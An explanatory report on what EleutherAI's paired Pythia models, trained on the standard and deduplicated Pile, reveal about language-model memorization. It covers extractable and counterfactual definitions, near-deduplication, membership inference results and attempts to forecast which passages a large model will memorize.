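# What paired language models trained on standard and deduplicated data show about memorization

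## The released models and the two meanings of memorization

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Developers train these models on enormous collections of writing. Besides learning grammar and facts, the models sometimes retain whole passages word for word, which researchers call memorization. Memorization raises worries about privacy and copyright, since a model that has stored someone's address or a chapter of a novel may reproduce it for a stranger. It is also the simplest case of a broader question about how far anyone can trace what a model does back to the particular texts it learned from.

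Companies usually keep their training data private and publish the finished model at most. A few research groups release the model along with its training data, the order in which the model processed that data, and copies of the model from many points during training. Some also train models in pairs, or twins, intended to differ only in one feature of the training data. The best-known twins belong to Pythia, a suite of models that EleutherAI released in 2023. EleutherAI is an open research group that began as an online collective of volunteers.

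### Pythia's training run

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common word is usually a single token, a rare one several. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. During training, a program compares those probabilities with the token that really came next, and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output, also known as weights) so that the real token becomes slightly more probable. For a text x made of tokens x₁ to xₙ, training pushes up the log-likelihood:

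log p(x) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

The learning rate controls how far each adjustment moves the parameters. In Pythia, it rises briefly at the start of training and then falls for the rest of the run.

Each adjustment, or step, uses a whole batch of text. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, used batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens each, or about 2.1 million tokens per step. A run lasts 143,000 steps, which comes to about 300 billion tokens. The team saved 154 checkpoints per model, each a copy of the model's weights at a particular step: one before training began, one after every 1,000 steps, and ten more at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512.

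EleutherAI trained two models at each of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. It trained the standard models on the Pile, a public collection of English-language datasets, and the deduplicated models on the same collection after removing near-copies of documents.

Within each corpus, all eight model sizes were trained on the same sequences in the same order and with the same batch size, so at any given step they have all processed exactly the same text. This batch size was four to eight times what was customary for models under a billion parameters. The peak learning rate differs between sizes, from 0.001 for the 70-million-parameter model to 0.00012 for the 12-billion-parameter one, so a comparison between sizes is partly a comparison between learning rates.

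An epoch is one full pass through the training data. Each model trains on 300 billion tokens. The standard Pile has 334 billion, so a standard model stops after about nine tenths of an epoch. (Biderman and colleagues also give the Pile's size as 300 billion tokens, but that is the length of the run.) The deduplicated Pile has 207 billion, so a run of the same length goes through all of it once and nearly half of it again.

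This creates a confound, a second difference between the models that could explain a result attributed to deduplication. If a text occurs once in each corpus, the deduplicated model may have trained on it twice and the standard model at most once. This complicates comparisons of how many passages each model memorized. The team considered the repetition useful because researchers can compare checkpoints from just before and just after the second epoch begins, and it found no sign that the repeated data lowered scores on standard tests.

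### Why EleutherAI built it

Biderman and colleagues wanted to know how language models change during training and how those changes depend on model size. They found no public suite that met all three of their requirements: public models with public data, a documented training history with checkpoints that researchers could match to the data seen so far, and consistent design across a wide range of sizes. By their count, OPT, a suite from Meta, offered as few as two checkpoints for some models, and GPT-2 offered only the final one.

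Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) faced the same shortage when choosing models for *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, an early memorization study on Pythia. They considered three alternatives to Pythia. EleutherAI's earlier GPT-Neo models were trained on slightly different data from one another. Some sizes of BLOOM, a multilingual suite from an international collaboration, had only three partially trained checkpoints, and Cerebras-GPT had none.

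The public data order is probably the most valuable part of the release for studying memorization. EleutherAI published a tool that reconstructs the contents of every batch, so a researcher can find the step at which a model was trained on a passage and test the checkpoints just before and after it. Without the order, a researcher could show that a finished model reproduces a passage, but not whether it could already do so before training on it.

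### How near-deduplication works

Large text collections contain a lot of repeated text. Websites mirror each other, newspapers reprint agency stories under new headlines, and the Pile includes some of its parts more than once by design. Exact copies are easy to find, but finding near-copies requires a measure of similarity. EleutherAI used MinHash, a standard technique, with a threshold of 0.87.

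The method starts by cutting each document into short overlapping runs of words and treating the document as the set of its runs. The similarity of two documents A and B is the number of runs they share, divided by the number of distinct runs in the two together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose two documents have 100 runs each. If they share 94, they have 106 distinct runs between them and a similarity of 94/106, or about 0.89, which is above Pythia's threshold of 0.87. If they share 93, the similarity is 93/107, just under the threshold, and both documents stay.

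Computing this for every pair in a collection of many millions of documents would take far too long. MinHash instead estimates it using a hash function, a rule that turns each run of words into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same run. For each document, the program keeps only the smallest number. Every distinct run in the two documents combined has the same chance of producing the smallest number, and the two documents' smallest numbers match if and only if that run occurs in both. The probability of a match is therefore J. Using a hundred or so different hash functions, the program reduces each document to a list of that many numbers, and the share of positions at which two lists match estimates the documents' similarity.

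Locality-sensitive hashing avoids comparing every pair of lists. The program divides each list into b bands of r numbers and compares two documents only if at least one band matches completely. Two documents with similarity J are therefore compared with probability 1 − (1 − Jʳ)ᵇ. With suitable b and r, this probability is close to zero for unrelated documents and rises steeply near the threshold.

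Deduplication reduced the Pile from 334 to 207 billion tokens. The procedure compares whole documents, so it doesn't remove passages that recur in otherwise different ones, such as a licence notice at the top of two programs or a famous speech quoted in a thousand essays. A passage's duplicate count, the number of times it or a near-copy occurs in the training data, can therefore still be high in the deduplicated corpus. When the procedure does find a cluster of near-copies, it keeps one, so the deduplicated model has normally been trained on that text too. Comparing the paired Pythia models can show the effect of extra copies, but not the effect of never training on a text at all.

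### Extractable memorization

The most common test is to give the model the beginning of a passage from its training data and see whether it produces the rest. Biderman and colleagues, in the memorization study, call a string k-extractable if it exists in the training data and the model generates it from the k tokens that came before it. They set k to 32 and checked the next 32 tokens. They used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, so the same prompt gives the same output every time.

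All 32 tokens have to be right for the passage to count as memorized. To record near misses as well, the study defines a memorization score, the fraction of positions at which the generated token matches the true one:

score = (1/N) × Σ 1(true token at position i = generated token at position i), with N = 32

The paper illustrates the score with an invented ten-token example. The prompt is "The patient name is", and the true continuation says that Jane Doe lives in the United States. The model instead writes that John Doe lives in the United Kingdom. Three tokens are wrong (the first name, the pronoun and the last word of the country), so the score is 0.7. A token counts as correct only if it is in the right position, so the score can be low even when most of the true words appear. This happens in another of the paper's examples, where the model inserts a word and rephrases slightly, which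 shifts the later tokens out of position and lowers the score to 0.3.

The Pythia team called the choice of a 32-token prompt and a 32-token continuation largely arbitrary. Running text through a model takes about a third of the computing that training on it does, so testing the whole corpus at the seven checkpoints the memorization study examined would have taken more computing than training the models. The memorization study therefore tested only the first 64 tokens of each 2,048-token sequence. In the Pythia paper, Biderman and colleagues also used only the first 64 tokens, but they did so to keep other differences between passages from skewing their comparison of early and late training data. Counts of memorized sequences in Pythia studies therefore cover only these openings, which make up about 3% of the text.

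Other researchers use these terms differently. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, uses "extractable" on its own for text that can be obtained from a model with any prompt, without access to the training data. When the tester supplies the true beginning of the passage, the survey calls the memorization "discoverable" or "k-extractable". Papers on Pythia nearly always use "extractable" for the test with the true beginning, and this report does the same from here on. The survey also reports that greedy decoding, which always takes the top token, misses a good deal of memorized text. In one study it reviews, sampling outputs at random nearly doubled leakage, so a passage that the model doesn't reproduce in the 32-token test may still leak.

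### Counterfactual memorization

A passage can also pass the test even if the model didn't need to see it in training. For example, the training data might include a web page that lists the whole numbers from 1 to 500. A competent model prompted with a stretch starting at 101 will continue the list correctly well past 32 tokens. The output matches the page exactly, so by the extractable definition the model has memorized it. But the model would have produced the same output without that page in its training data, because it can count.

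The second definition deals with this by asking what training on the text changed. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, write it as a difference between two outcomes:

counterfactual memorization of x = Y(x, trained with x) − Y(x, trained without x)

Y is any measure of how well the model predicts the text. Lesci and colleagues mostly use the log-likelihood. For the page of numbers, both terms are high and the difference is close to zero. For a random password that occurs in one document, the first term may be high while the second is very low. In that case, nearly all of the model's success comes from training on that document.

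A passage can also be memorized by the counterfactual definition but not by the extractable one. In an invented example, a 32-token passage containing someone's medical history has a log-likelihood of −90 in a model that never read it and −60 in one that did. Training has made the passage about ten trillion times more probable, which is a large counterfactual effect. But the typical probability per token has only risen from about 6% to 15%, so greedy decoding will almost certainly choose a wrong token somewhere in the passage, and it won't count as extractable.

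Lesci and colleagues point out that the first definition is a special case of the second, with an added assumption. Let Y equal 1 if the model reproduces the passage and 0 if it does not. The extractable test measures Y for a model trained on the passage and assumes that Y would be 0 if the model had never seen it. That seems reasonable for a long and complicated passage, which a model would be unlikely to reproduce exactly without having seen it. The assumption fails for short or formulaic text, where the test result reflects both memorization and how easy the passage was to predict.

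The better definition depends on the purpose. A publisher worried about a model reproducing its books can use the extractable test to measure that directly. Someone who wants to know how a document changed a model needs the counterfactual definition. Many disagreements in this literature, including one about whether it matters when in training a text appears, look smaller once it is clear which kind of memorization each side measured.

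### The missing half of the comparison

The counterfactual definition is hard to apply because no one can observe the same model both with and without a given text in its training data. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. It also arises in medicine, where a patient cannot both take a drug and not take it.

The most direct remedy is to train many models, some with the text and some without, and average the results. For large models this is very expensive. Lesci and colleagues add that the average describes how a certain kind of model tends to behave over many possible training runs, while researchers often want to know about one particular model. Influence functions instead use calculus to estimate, without retraining, how the parameters would shift if a text were removed from the training set. The method assumes that the training objective has a single smooth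 valley and that the model has reached the bottom of it, but language models generally meet neither condition.

A less demanding option is to study groups of texts instead of individual ones. If the order of the data is random, the texts in one batch are on average like those in any other batch, or like texts held back from training. Researchers can then use the model's performance on texts it has not read to estimate how it would have performed on the texts it has read without training on them. The conclusions hold for the average text in a batch but reveal little about any single text. Lesci and colleagues use this method, which is possible because the data order is public.

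Paired models can also stand in for a comparison between training with a text and training without it, because their training data differs in a known way. How well they do so depends on the pair. Deduplication altered a third of the Pile at once, so a difference on one passage may partly result from changes in the rest of the training data. The 2025 Hubble suite comes closer to the intended comparison, because researchers inserted chosen texts a known number of times into the training data of its perturbed models but not its standard models.

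Random variation between training runs is another difficulty. Every run depends on a seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the data, so two runs on identical data with different seeds will produce somewhat different models. The original Pythia release has one run per size and corpus, so it can't show how large these differences are. For this reason, PolyPythias, a 2025 extension, retrains the smaller Pythia models with new seeds.

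### The open suites today

Pythia is old for the field. *Introducing Olmicro*, a 30 November 2026 announcement from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), notes that Pythia's largest model scores around chance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Researchers still use the suite. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) tests two Pythia models, and *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) uses three sizes because their checkpoints are public, but excludes models below 410 million parameters as too weak.

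The main alternative is Ai2's OLMo family, now spelled Olmo. Ai2's *Olmo 3* introduced models of 7 and 32 billion parameters in November 2025, and version 3.1 followed that December with improved 32-billion models. The release is complete enough for others to repeat the training. In *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*, Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained the 7-billion model again from scratch on Google's hardware and matched the original on held-out tests. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) added a 7-billion model with a different architecture and the same 6 trillion training tokens as Olmo 3 7B, so comparing the two can't show the effect of changing the data.

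The newest member is Olmicro, which Ai2 describes as an attempt to fill the gap left by Pythia's age. It has five sizes and 1,707 checkpoints, and it is far more capable than Pythia for its size. It is in one way less suited to studying memorization, because a comparison across sizes also compares amounts of data, which Pythia's designers took care to avoid. The smallest Olmicro model trained on 423 billion tokens before the final stages, and the largest training budget was 5.07 trillion. Olmicro also has no counterpart trained on altered data.

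Ai2 (2025) released DataDecide, a suite of models trained on 25 datasets, to help developers choose training data. The datasets differ in many respects, so two DataDecide models are rarely twins in the strict sense.

| Suite | Models | What varies within it | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (2023) | 16 models, 70 million to 12 billion parameters | Size; standard or deduplicated corpus | Weights, 154 checkpoints per model, data, data order, code |
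| PolyPythias (2025) | Repeat runs of small Pythia models, up to 410 million | Seed | Weights, checkpoints, data order |
| Olmo 3 and 3.1 (2025) | 7 and 32 billion | Size; training after the base model | Weights, checkpoints, data, code, logs |
| DataDecide (2025) | 1,050 models | Dataset (25 of them) | Weights, about 30,000 checkpoints, datasets |
| Hubble (2025) | 1 and 8 billion | Size; amount of training data; inserted texts or none | Weights, checkpoints, data, code |
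| Olmicro (2026) | Five models, 275 million to 2.7 billion | Size, and amount of training data with it | Weights, 1,707 checkpoints in all, data, code, logs |

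## Comparing the twins: what removing duplicates changed

EleutherAI trained a deduplicated version of each Pythia model because research from 2021 and 2022 suggested that removing duplicates produces better models that memorize less. That research found a large effect on memorization, but the effect is small between the Pythia twins. There are several possible reasons for this.

### Earlier experiments on duplicated text

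The best-known experiment used C4, a large collection of web pages. C4's compilers had already removed repeated paragraphs, but Lee, Ippolito and colleagues still found one 61-word sentence about wedding design 61,036 times in the collection (*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, 2021).

"Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better" cleaned C4 in two ways. One method deleted any run of 50 or more tokens that also occurred elsewhere in the collection, which removed about 7% of the tokens. The other used MinHash to find groups of near-identical documents and kept one from each group, which removed about 3% of the documents. The paper then trained three 1.5-billion-parameter models for about two epochs each, one on the original C4 and one on each cleaned version.

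Each model generated 100,000 passages without a prompt. Lee and colleagues counted a token as memorized if it was part of a 50-token sequence that also appears in the training data.

| Training data | Memorized tokens after one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| C4 without near-copies of documents | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| C4 without repeated 50-token runs | 0.138% | 0.168% |

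After one epoch, the model trained on the original data copied ten to fourteen times as much as the other two. Removing duplicates did not make those two models worse at predicting new text, and it made them noticeably better on one Wikipedia test. They still copied more when the prompt came from a duplicated text than from a unique one, so Lee and colleagues thought stricter deduplication might be necessary.

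Removing so little text probably had such a large effect because models regenerate duplicated sequences disproportionately often. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) measured how often models regenerate a training sequence, depending on its duplicate count. On average, a sequence with ten copies came out about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one. The ratio would be 10 if models reproduced text in proportion to its frequency, and 1,000 if the rate grew with the cube of the duplicate count. Most of the text that a model copies therefore comes from a small, heavily duplicated part of its data.

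Kandpal and colleagues also had two of Lee's models generate a million passages each. The model trained on the original C4 reproduced 1,427,212 different 400-character sequences from the training data. The model trained on C4 with repeated stretches of text removed reproduced 68,090, about 21 times fewer.

Duplicates can also make a model perform worse overall. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models at Anthropic on 100 billion tokens each. In a typical run, 90% of the tokens were unique text and 10% came from repeating a small sample. Repeating a large sample a few times or a tiny sample a great many times did little harm, and the harm peaked between these extremes. When they repeated 0.1% of the data 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters performed about as well as a model half its size.

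Hernandez and colleagues suspect that in this middle range the model can memorize the sample, but that doing so uses up much of its capacity. Performance fell most on a test of copying a paragraph from earlier in the same text. With 3% repeated data, models did as badly on this test as models a third of their size, although their overall predictions were only slightly worse.

### What EleutherAI found

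On this evidence, the deduplicated Pythia models should have memorized far less than their twins, and they might also have scored better on benchmarks.

The standard 12-billion-parameter model memorized 1.62% of its training sequences, or about 2.4 million out of 146 million, in a test that gives the model 32 tokens and checks whether it reproduces the next 32. The deduplicated models memorized a smaller share of their data, but Biderman and colleagues describe the decrease as slight in their memorization study. They suggest that the deduplicated models' extra half epoch of training may have offset the benefit of removing duplicates.

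Benchmark scores did not clearly improve either. In the Pythia paper, Biderman and colleagues note that this contradicts most other research but agrees with EleutherAI's experience with an earlier model. They suggest that the Pile's deliberate repetition of some of its parts may be less harmful than researchers usually assume, or that the gains in other studies may have more to do with the quality of the data those studies used.

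The benchmark result doesn't necessarily conflict with Anthropic's experiments. If most duplicated text in the Pile occurs only a few times, Hernandez and colleagues found little damage from that amount of repetition. The deduplicated models also trained on repeated data, since they went through nearly half of their corpus twice.

### How often each twin trained on a text

The number of passes each model makes through its corpus partly explains the small difference in memorization. In the same amount of training, the standard model makes 0.90 of a pass and the deduplicated model makes 1.45. If the full Pile contains d near-identical versions of a text and deduplication keeps one, the standard model trains on some version of it 0.90 × d times on average, and the deduplicated model 1.45 times.

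| Near-copies in the full Pile | Standard model, average times trained on | Deduplicated model, average times trained on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.45 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.45 |
| 10 | 9 | 1.45 |
| 100 | 90 | 1.45 |

So the deduplicated model trained less on texts with two or more copies, but about 60% more on texts with only one. Kandpal and colleagues found that doubling the number of epochs made a small model regenerate training text about three times as often, regardless of how many copies the text had. If the same were true of Pythia, a deduplicated model would regenerate single-copy texts about twice as often as its twin.

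Lee and colleagues largely avoided this problem. They gave each model the same number of passes through its data, and because they had removed so little of C4, the total amount of training was also nearly the same. But deduplicating the Pile removed 38% of its tokens, so EleutherAI couldn't match both the amount of training and the number of passes, and it chose to match the amount of training.

But the extra half epoch is probably not the whole explanation. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, a full second epoch raised the copying rates of the two deduplicated models by about 40% and 20%, but they still copied only a ninth to a sixth as much as the original model.

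The type of test probably matters too. Lee and Kandpal let the models generate text freely, so the most duplicated texts dominated the results. EleutherAI instead prompted the models with the opening of every training sequence. A memorized text with ten copies then counts ten times as much as a memorized text with one, whereas in free generation it would appear about a thousand times as often. EleutherAI's test is therefore much less sensitive to the heavily duplicated text that deduplication removes.

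### The denominator problem

Biderman and colleagues give each model's memorization rate as a share of its own training data. Deduplication therefore changes the denominator of the rate as well as the numerator, and the twins' rates refer to different collections of text.

Removing duplicates can lower the measured memorization rate even when a model memorizes the same texts. Suppose a corpus of 1,000 sequences contains 20 copies of one licence notice and 980 unique texts. A model trained on it memorizes the licence and 5 of the unique texts. All 20 copies of the licence count as memorized, so the rate is 25/1,000, or 2.5%. Deduplication leaves 981 sequences. If a new model trained on these memorizes the licence and the same 5 texts, its rate is 6/981, or 0.6%, about a quarter of the original rate.

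This effect exaggerates the benefit of deduplication, which makes the slight decrease in Pythia more surprising. In the example, the deduplicated model would have to memorize about 23 unique texts instead of 5 for its rate to be only slightly below 2.5%. The deduplicated Pythia models may similarly have memorized fewer of the heavily duplicated texts and more of the others, as the extra half epoch would suggest. The overall rates are not enough to tell whether this happened.

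A better test would use texts that occur in both corpora. Researchers would check both twins on the same texts, count each text once, and report the results separately by how many times the text appears in the full Pile.

In the C4 experiments, Kandpal and colleagues report that the number of regenerated sequences fell by a factor of 21 and their share of the training data by a factor of 20, from 0.14% to 0.007%. The two reductions are similar because deduplication removed so little of C4. They could differ much more for the Pile, where deduplication removed 38% of the data.

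### Other differences between the twins

The twins also differ in data order, so the standard model may have trained on a passage near the end of its run that its twin trained on near the beginning. This matters if a finished model better retains text from late in training. The differences should mostly cancel out when averaged over many passages, but they could affect the comparison for a single passage.

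Deduplication also changes the mix of sources, because some kinds of writing contain far more duplicates than others. Lee and colleagues' near-copy filter flagged 13.6% of the documents in a news collection but only 0.4% of those in a Wikipedia collection. Deduplicating the Pile also undoes some of its deliberate repetition. The deduplicated models therefore trained on a somewhat different mix of subjects and styles, which could affect both memorization and benchmark scores.

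Finally, EleutherAI trained only one model for each size and corpus, so a slight difference between twins could come from the random seed, though a tenfold difference is too large for that. The eight comparisons, one for each size, aren't independent, because any peculiarity of a data order affects all the models that share it. One of the two 2.8-billion-parameter models is also mislabelled, which makes that pair unreliable.

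Researchers can partly address the second-epoch problem by using earlier checkpoints. The deduplicated models begin their second epoch after about 98,700 steps, and EleutherAI saved checkpoints at steps 98,000 and 99,000. *MoPe* (2023), which presents a method for detecting training data, uses only deduplicated Pythia models, at the checkpoint closest to one full pass over the data.

Comparing early checkpoints still leaves a difference between the twins, because no pair of checkpoints matches both the amount of training and the share of the corpus covered. At step 98,000, the deduplicated model has been through 99% of its corpus and the standard model through 62% of its own. A text that appears once in each corpus is therefore 1.6 times as likely to have come up in the deduplicated run, and this ratio is the same at every step of the first epoch. The deduplicated model at step 89,000 and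 the standard model at its final step, 143,000, have each covered about 90% of their corpus, but by then the standard model has had 60% more training and its learning rate has fallen further.

### Membership inference on the twins

Membership inference, which means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data, is another way to look for traces of memorization. It can detect memorization that is too weak for the model to reproduce the text. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried five methods on the deduplicated Pythia models and four of the five on the standard ones. The simplest uses the model's loss, which is low when the model predicts a text well, and guesses that low-loss texts were in the training data. The most successful overall compares the loss with that of a second, reference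 model:

score(x) = loss of Pythia on x − loss of the reference model on x

The subtraction corrects for some texts being easy for any model to predict. A low score suggests that Pythia trained on the text.

For each of seven sources in the Pile, Duan and colleagues took 1,000 texts from the training set and 1,000 from the held-out test set. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a random training text looks more like training data to the method than a random held-out text does. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Most results were close to guessing. These are the scores of the reference method on the 12-billion-parameter twins for four of the sources:

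| Source | Standard model | Deduplicated model |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.639 | 0.579 |
| GitHub (program code) | 0.630 | 0.559 |
| PubMed Central (medical papers) | 0.582 | 0.559 |
| Pile-CC (web pages) | 0.567 | 0.582 |

Duan and colleagues conclude that deduplication makes membership inference harder, and the evidence is reasonable but uneven. With 1,000 texts on each side, the standard error of a score near 0.5 is about 0.013. The differences for Wikipedia and GitHub are much larger than that. The smaller differences for medical papers and web pages, including the one in the opposite direction, could be due to chance.

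The GitHub scores are a reason for particular caution. Duan and colleagues removed held-out texts that overlapped heavily with the training data. Because code is so repetitive, this left mostly unusual files, such as one containing a news article in Burmese. A method can partly succeed on such a set by distinguishing ordinary code from unusual files.

They accounted for the second epoch by testing the deduplicated models at step 99,000 and the standard models at the end of training. Another of their experiments suggests that this mattered. They tested 2.8-billion-parameter models from another project, which all trained on 55 billion tokens but repeated their data for between 1 and 14 epochs, and membership inference worked better on models trained for more epochs. It would therefore probably work somewhat better on the finished deduplicated Pythia models, which trained for 1.45 epochs, than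 on the checkpoints in the table, giving results closer to those for the standard models.

The more recent *AttenMIA* (2026) found even less difference. Its new method uses a model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and in most cases it gave nearly the same results on the standard and deduplicated Pythia models. The paper concludes that coarse deduplication does not remove the traces that such methods exploit, and that finer deduplication might be necessary but could also discard useful knowledge.

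### Near-copies that survive deduplication

Deduplication may also have a limited effect because it misses many near-copies. For example, two 100-word documents might differ in only four scattered words. If the program cuts them into overlapping runs of five words, as Lee and colleagues did, each document has 96 runs, and each changed word can alter five of them. The documents would then share 76 of 116 distinct runs, a similarity of 0.66. This is far below Pythia's threshold of 0.87, so both would stay in the corpus even though 96% of their words are the same.

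Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, tested whether models memorize such near-copies as if they were duplicates. They generated 100 artificial sequences of 100 tokens and inserted ten versions of each into one of 100 public-domain books. They then continued training an existing 1.3-billion-parameter model on the books and used membership inference to measure how well it had memorized the original version of each sequence.

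The AUC was 0.90 when the sequence appeared as ten exact copies, 0.87 when nine of the ten each had four random tokens replaced, and 0.68 when those nine each had 32 replaced. It was 0.59 when the sequence appeared only once, so the model had evidently combined what it learned from overlapping fragments. The absolute numbers would differ for a model trained from scratch on hundreds of billions of tokens, but the comparison between exact and altered copies is informative.

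Near-copies are common in the Pile. Shilov and colleagues found that almost 30% of sequences with exact duplicates also had at least one near-copy with at most four tokens changed. For 10% of the sequences, there were as many near-copies as exact copies. Studies that relate memorization to the number of exact copies, including Kandpal and colleagues', therefore often underestimate how much a model was trained on a text.

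Near-copies also affect the two kinds of memorization in opposite ways. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) trained 1,000 versions of a small language model on random halves of a set of 1,500 questions with answers. The set contained 1,000 unique items and 100 groups of five that shared a question but had answers differing by a token or so. Because about half of the models were trained without any given item, the team could directly measure its counterfactual memorization, which is how much training on the item improved the model's predictions of it.

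This improvement was about a third as large for items with near-copies as for unique items (0.50 against 1.41), because a model that hasn't seen one version can still learn the answer from the others. Yet the models' answers for items with near-copies scored about five times higher on a standard measure of word overlap with the true text. Meeus and colleagues conclude that counterfactual memorization alone can badly underestimate the risk that a model will reproduce a text.

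Deduplication could therefore make a text less extractable while increasing its counterfactual memorization, because the one remaining copy is the model's only source for it. In that case, whether deduplication reduces memorization depends on which definition of memorization is used.

Some recent evidence suggests that the duplicate count has little effect on detection for ordinary sentences. In *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, Nik Khah (2026) looked up how many times sentences from six classic novels occur in the training data of Pythia's standard models and of OLMo-2, a family of models from Ai2. He then tested whether a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model's loss separates these sentences from others that do not occur in its data, most of which he made by changing one word. The AUC was 0.66 for sentences with 1 to 9 copies, 0.59 for those with 10 to 99, and 0.57 for those with 100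 to 999. It rose to 0.83 only for a set of twelve famous lines with a median of about 1,200 copies.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the thousandfold effect that Kandpal and colleagues found, because the two results measure different things. Kandpal's figure is for whole passages of 100 characters, or roughly 25 tokens, which become a thousand times more probable if each token becomes only about 1.3 times more probable. In Nik Khah's data, original sentences were about 1.5 times more probable per token than versions with one word changed, whether the original had one copy or a hundred. He attributes this advantage to the author's better choice of words. Such differences between sentences could easily hide an effect of duplication.

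To remove these differences, he also compared how well OLMo-2 and Pythia models predict the same sentence. Within each novel, the family whose training data contained more copies of a sentence tended to predict it slightly better. But the rank correlation between the difference in copies and the difference in loss was only about −0.08, which explains less than 1% of the variation. The two families also differ in much more than duplicate counts, so they are a poor substitute for twins.

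The famous lines have many copies because they are famous, and they also appear in altered quotations and discussions that an exact count misses. To separate the effect of copies from the effect of fame, researchers have to assign the duplicate counts at random, as the Hubble team did.

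## Extraction studies: which passages are memorized, and whether that can be forecast

In a simpler kind of study, researchers prompt unmodified released models with their own training text and list the passages each model reproduces. They have used these lists to ask whether the reproduced passages could have been predicted before training finished, and what kinds of text they contain.

### Forecasting what a large model will memorize

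In their memorization study, Biderman and colleagues imagine an engineer who is about to train a large model on data that includes text the model must not reproduce. This text might be personal information that filters missed, or copyrighted books that a developer wants to train on without the model reciting them. The engineer wants to find out, using little compute, whether the full model would memorize these texts.

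The study tested two cheap forecasts for Pythia's 12-billion-parameter model. One used the smaller Pythia models, and the other used early checkpoints of the 12-billion model itself. Each forecast was simply that the finished model would memorize the same sequences as the cheaper one. Two numbers measure how well this works:

precision = sequences memorized by both / sequences memorized by the cheaper model

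recall = sequences memorized by both / sequences memorized by the finished 12-billion model

The cost of training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, which gives the second column below.

| Cheaper model | Cost, as a share of the full run | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 0.6% | 0.956 | 0.197 |
| 410 million | 3% | 0.940 | 0.401 |
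| 1 billion | 8% | 0.931 | 0.512 |
| 2.8 billion | 23% | 0.909 | 0.658 |
| 6.9 billion | 58% | 0.884 | 0.795 |
| 12 billion, after 23 million sequences | 16% | 0.918 | 0.500 |
| 12 billion, after 85 million sequences | 58% | 0.911 | 0.711 |

Precision is high at every model size. If even the smallest model reproduces a sequence, the largest almost certainly will too. But an engineer who has to rule out a leak needs high recall, because a miss means paying for the full run and getting a model that leaks, while a false alarm only means some extra work on a cheap model. Of the roughly 2.4 million sequences that the finished model memorized, the 70-million model missed about 1.9 million, and the 6.9-billion model still missed nearly half a million.

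The smallest model's failure to reproduce a sequence is therefore almost no evidence that the largest model won't memorize it. The 12-billion-parameter model memorized 1.6% of all sequences and about 1.3% of those that the 70-million-parameter model failed to reproduce. For sequences that the 6.9-billion-parameter model failed to reproduce, the figure drops to about 0.3%, but training that model takes more than half as much compute as the full run.

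Small models also forecast memorization more efficiently than early checkpoints. The 1-billion-parameter model has slightly higher recall than the first checkpoint of the 12-billion-parameter model and uses about half the compute. Biderman and colleagues compared forecasts made with equal compute and found that larger models did better on very small budgets, but the smallest model did best above about a tenth of the full training compute. They recommend training a small model and putting the sensitive texts early in its data, so that the test covers them.

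An earlier draft of the study came to the opposite conclusion because an error in the analysis code swapped the first checkpoint's precision and recall, giving a recall of 0.918 and a precision of 0.500. The draft therefore advised developers to train on sensitive texts first and then check an early checkpoint. The corrected paper withdrew this advice. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a position paper, still repeats the earlier finding that checkpoints predict memorization better than smaller models do, although it also calls the forecasting problem "still open".

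The corrected results also held for the deduplicated models. Recall was 0.218 for the 70-million-parameter model, 0.807 for the 6.9-billion model and 0.523 for the first 12-billion checkpoint. Heavily duplicated documents are therefore not the main reason the forecasts fail. But the deduplicated models share most of their text and all of their training settings with the standard ones, so these results are only weak evidence about other model families. *LLM360* (2023) repeated part of the analysis on Amber, another model released with its data and checkpoints. More than 1% of sequences were extractable, and these were largely the same across checkpoints. Amber comes in only one size, so the analysis couldn't test whether memorization in small models predicts memorization in large ones.

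### Emergent memorization

Biderman and colleagues use the term "emergent memorization" for cases where a large model memorizes data and no one could have predicted this from the behaviour of smaller models. They borrowed the term from work on emergent abilities, where small models fail a task almost completely and larger ones suddenly succeed. They acknowledge that the comparison is loose. Recall in the table rises steadily with model size. The total number of memorized passages also grows gradually, so the difficulty is predicting which passages a model will memorize.

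Part of that difficulty may come from the all-or-nothing test, which counts a passage as not memorized even when a small model gets 31 of the 32 tokens right. *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2024) instead sorted passages into five bands by the share of tokens that deduplicated Pythia models got right. Most passages stayed in the same band from one model size to the next, including over 90% of those in the top band. A few fell from the top band to a low one, which suggested to Chen and colleagues that some passages are memorized more or less at random.

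If so, no forecast could be perfect. A different seed would probably also change which passages a 12-billion-parameter model memorizes. With only one run per corpus, we cannot tell how much of the gap between 0.795 and 1 is due to model size.

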